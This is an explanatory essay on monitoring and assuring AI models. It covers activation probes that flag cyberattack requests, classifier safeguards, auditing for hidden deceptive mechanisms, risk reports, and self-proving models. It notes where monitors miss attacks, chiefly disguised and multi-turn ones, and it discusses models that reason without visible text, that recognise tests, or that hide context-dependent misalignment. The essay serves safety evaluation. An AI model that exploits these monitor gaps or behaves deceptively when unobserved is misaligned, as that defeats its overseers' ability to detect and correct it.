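A monitor classifies every conversation, so its operators need to know how often it misses harmful conversations and how often it flags harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 10 million conversations are harmful. If a monitor catches 99% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it catches 99 and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 100 is real. Perfect detection would catch one more harmful conversation, while halving the false-alarm rate would spare reviewers about 5,000 harmless ones.

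Google DeepMind faced this trade-off when it developed probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to separate from legitimate ones because security staff and students also ask how attacks work. The paper's findings informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini products.

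The probes read activations that Gemini already computes in a middle layer, so running a probe takes less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have another language model classify each request. The simplest probe scores every token and averages the scores, which works badly on long prompts. Suppose an average above 0 triggers an alarm, and a prompt contains 100 suspicious tokens that score 10 each. If the other 900 tokens score −1, the average is 0.1 and the alarm goes off. If there are 999,900 other tokens instead, the average is almost −1 and the alarm doesn't go off.

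A probe that uses the highest score instead of the average avoids this problem, but a long harmless prompt then has a million chances to produce one high score. One such probe caught every attack in the long prompts but flagged 82% of the harmless ones. Kramár and colleagues selected a compromise that computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

The table compares this design with the averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to classify the requests.

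| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms, ordinary coding requests | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, long coding requests | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| False alarms, legitimate security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Misses, short attacks | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Misses, attacks in long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Misses, attacks over several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
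| Misses, deliberately disguised attacks | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The new design largely solved the problem with long prompts without being trained on any. Training an existing type of probe directly on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Conversations with several turns remained difficult even though the training data included them. No probe was best on every test.

According to these figures, if the mix of attacks changes but each kind stays the same, the selected probe's miss rate can't exceed its highest miss rate on any single kind, about 42%. The tests can't support a claim about kinds of attack that weren't tested. A monitor's average miss rate is also misleading when users seek out the cases it misses.

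The results also depend on how the researchers weigh false alarms against missed attacks. To set the alarm threshold, Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack, and 25 times as bad as a false alarm on a legitimate security question. An operator with other priorities would choose a different threshold. Using the same weights, they report that their best probe outperforms the language models, but their table shows a lower overall error for Flash (2.04%) than for the best new probe (2.50%). The uncertainty ranges are wide, so the difference may not be real.

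Using the probe for clear cases and Flash only for uncertain ones takes less compute than using Flash for everything. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination had a lower overall error than either method alone, although the uncertainty was again large.

A second check would help in the earlier example too. Suppose Flash reviewed all the alarms, and every false alarm was a legitimate security question. At the rates in the table, about 1,400 of the 10,000 false alarms and 91 of the 99 real ones would remain. About 6% of the remaining alarms would be real, compared with 1% before. This assumes that the two monitors make mistakes independently. If they tend to misjudge the same questions, reviewers will face more false alarms than this estimate suggests.

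False-alarm rates are much easier to measure than miss rates, because almost all real traffic is harmless. Kramár and colleagues used real coding requests, with personal details removed, to measure false alarms, but relied on curated or generated attacks to measure misses. If one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, people would have to read about 30 million conversations from real traffic to find 300 harmful ones. The monitor would have to catch all 300 for us to be 95% confident that it misses no more than about 1%.

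How many false alarms an operator can accept depends on what happens after an alarm. Anthropic's announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says Fable 5's safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes catch harmless requests. In 10 million sessions, that could mean almost 500,000 alarms, far too many for people to review. But after an alarm, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which is often a minor inconvenience to the user. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 says the company's classifiers will continue to block some benign uses as a precaution.

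Monitors that read activations may become more important if models' written reasoning reveals less. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that translate internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but Lindsey says these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

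The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute also cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. A monitor with an unknown miss rate is still worth running as an extra check, because every additional problem it catches is a gain. But operators can't say how much it reduces the risk, so they can't use it to justify removing another safeguard.

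### Approving a model because a mechanism is absent

A developer might want to release a model on the ground that it has no mechanism for, say, deceiving its operators. This is the opposite of what an auditor tries to establish. Let $D(x)=1$ when the mechanism affects the model's behaviour on input $x$, and let $\mathcal{Z}$ contain all the relevant inputs. The auditor has to find one $x$ in $\mathcal{Z}$ with $D(x)=1$. The developer has to show that

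$$D(x)=0\quad\text{for every }x\in\mathcal{Z}.$$

Average agreement can't establish that a mechanism is absent, because a high average can hide rare failures. Finding nothing in a search of the model's internals is also weak evidence, unless the search would have found the mechanism if it were there. The developer could shrink the set of inputs $\mathcal{Z}$ by enforcing a written operating domain, or estimate how often the mechanism acts, but a low estimate supports a claim of low risk rather than absence. For large language models, nobody has a proof that comes close to covering all relevant inputs. The certificates for attention heads in GPT-2 don't cover even a one-word change to the input.

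Anthropic bases its own assessment on weaker claims. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is similar in form to a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The report's argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings has eight main claims, most of them about likelihood or expected harm. One is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and another is that harm from known misalignment is likely to be mitigated.

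The report calls severe, *pervasive* hidden misalignment "very unlikely", but for severe, *context-dependent* hidden misalignment it claims only that the expected harm is low. This difference makes sense, because a problem that affects behaviour in most situations should show up in ordinary tests, while one that appears only in unusual situations could escape them. The claim about context-dependent misalignment would be the hardest to turn into a claim of absence, since it would have to cover every context.

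Four lines of evidence support the claim about pervasive misalignment: earlier Anthropic models, experiments with training processes designed to cause problems, the training of the current models, and the alignment tests. The report describes each as making such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and draws a stronger conclusion from all four together. This is reasonable to the extent that they could fail for different reasons. But if models often recognise tests, that could weaken both the current test results and the lessons from earlier models. The report lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that context-dependent misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected.

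The argument also doesn't depend entirely on misalignment being absent, because it claims that Anthropic's safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if pervasive misalignment exists. If the chance of such misalignment were 2% and the safeguards would fail 40% of the time, the combined risk would be 0.8%. Someone who rejects that figure can dispute either number. An approval that rests only on the absence of misalignment has no second safeguard if misalignment turns out to be present.

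Claims about the degree of risk can be revised as evidence arrives. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" rather than "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. If Anthropic had claimed that its models never behave in a certain way, one confirmed instance of that behavior would have disproved the claim. The advantage of such a claim is that it is clear exactly what would disprove it, whereas it is hard to say how many incidents should change a rating from "very low" to "low".

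### Checking each answer instead of the model

People who need to trust a particular answer may not need to understand the model that produced it. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes *self-proving models*, which give an answer and then try to prove to a checking program that it is correct. People write this program by hand for a particular task, and it is simpler than the model. It can send the model several rounds of queries before accepting or rejecting the answer.

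Their experiment uses the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two others exactly. Suppose the model says that the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 is 6. It can prove this by supplying the numbers −1 and 3, because

$$(-1)\times 84+3\times 30=6.$$

The checking program confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, so it must divide 6, and no common divisor can be larger. If the model had answered 3, no pair of whole numbers would have worked, because every such combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

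The method combines a worst-case guarantee with an average-case one. The worst-case guarantee, called *soundness*, belongs to the checking program $V$. For every question $x$, every wrong answer $y$ and every model $M'$ that tries to defend it,

$$\Pr[V\text{ accepts }y]\le s,$$

where $s$ is a small error probability, which is zero in this experiment. The average-case guarantee belongs to the trained model, which answers and proves its answers successfully on at least a share $\beta$ of questions from a given distribution. Its accuracy on that distribution is then at least $\beta-s$. If the questions change, the model may fail to prove more of its answers, but the program will still reject the wrong ones.

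Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters on pairs of numbers up to 10,000. Without proofs, it gave the right answer 99.8% of the time. After training on examples of valid proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers. Further training that rewarded the model whenever the program accepted a proof raised this to 78.3%. The model did best when it was also shown intermediate steps of the calculation, giving correct answers 98.6% of the time and valid proofs 96.0% of the time. Out of 1,000 answers from that model, a user would accept about 960, all of them correct, and reject about 40, of which about 26 would also be correct. Getting the guarantee therefore means losing some answers and accepting slightly lower accuracy.

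In principle, the approach covers many precisely defined problems, including every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Amit and colleagues also count as examples existing systems that write proofs in formal languages such as Lean, where a computer checks every step. But their training methods need a separate model for each task, and somebody has to define a correct answer before writing the checking program. Nobody has such a definition for wise advice or an honest reply. A valid proof also covers only the answer it accompanies, so it can't show that the model will behave well in other ways.

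*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) compares approaches of this kind with the work of Gross and colleagues, who used an understanding of small transformers to construct proofs of their accuracy. Access to a model's internals gave Gross and colleagues stronger guarantees, but as of 2024 their method did not scale to the larger problems studied in the paper. The paper suggests combining the two approaches.

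If a task has no checking program, a person may have to judge the model's argument. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that classical theory assumes the verifier carries out every check exactly, while a human reviewer can make mistakes. It also distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance whatever strategy the model uses from guarantees about average error over a set of tasks. If a reviewer wrongly accepts 5% of the bad arguments in a trial, that figure is only an average over those arguments, and the rate could be much higher with a more persuasive model.
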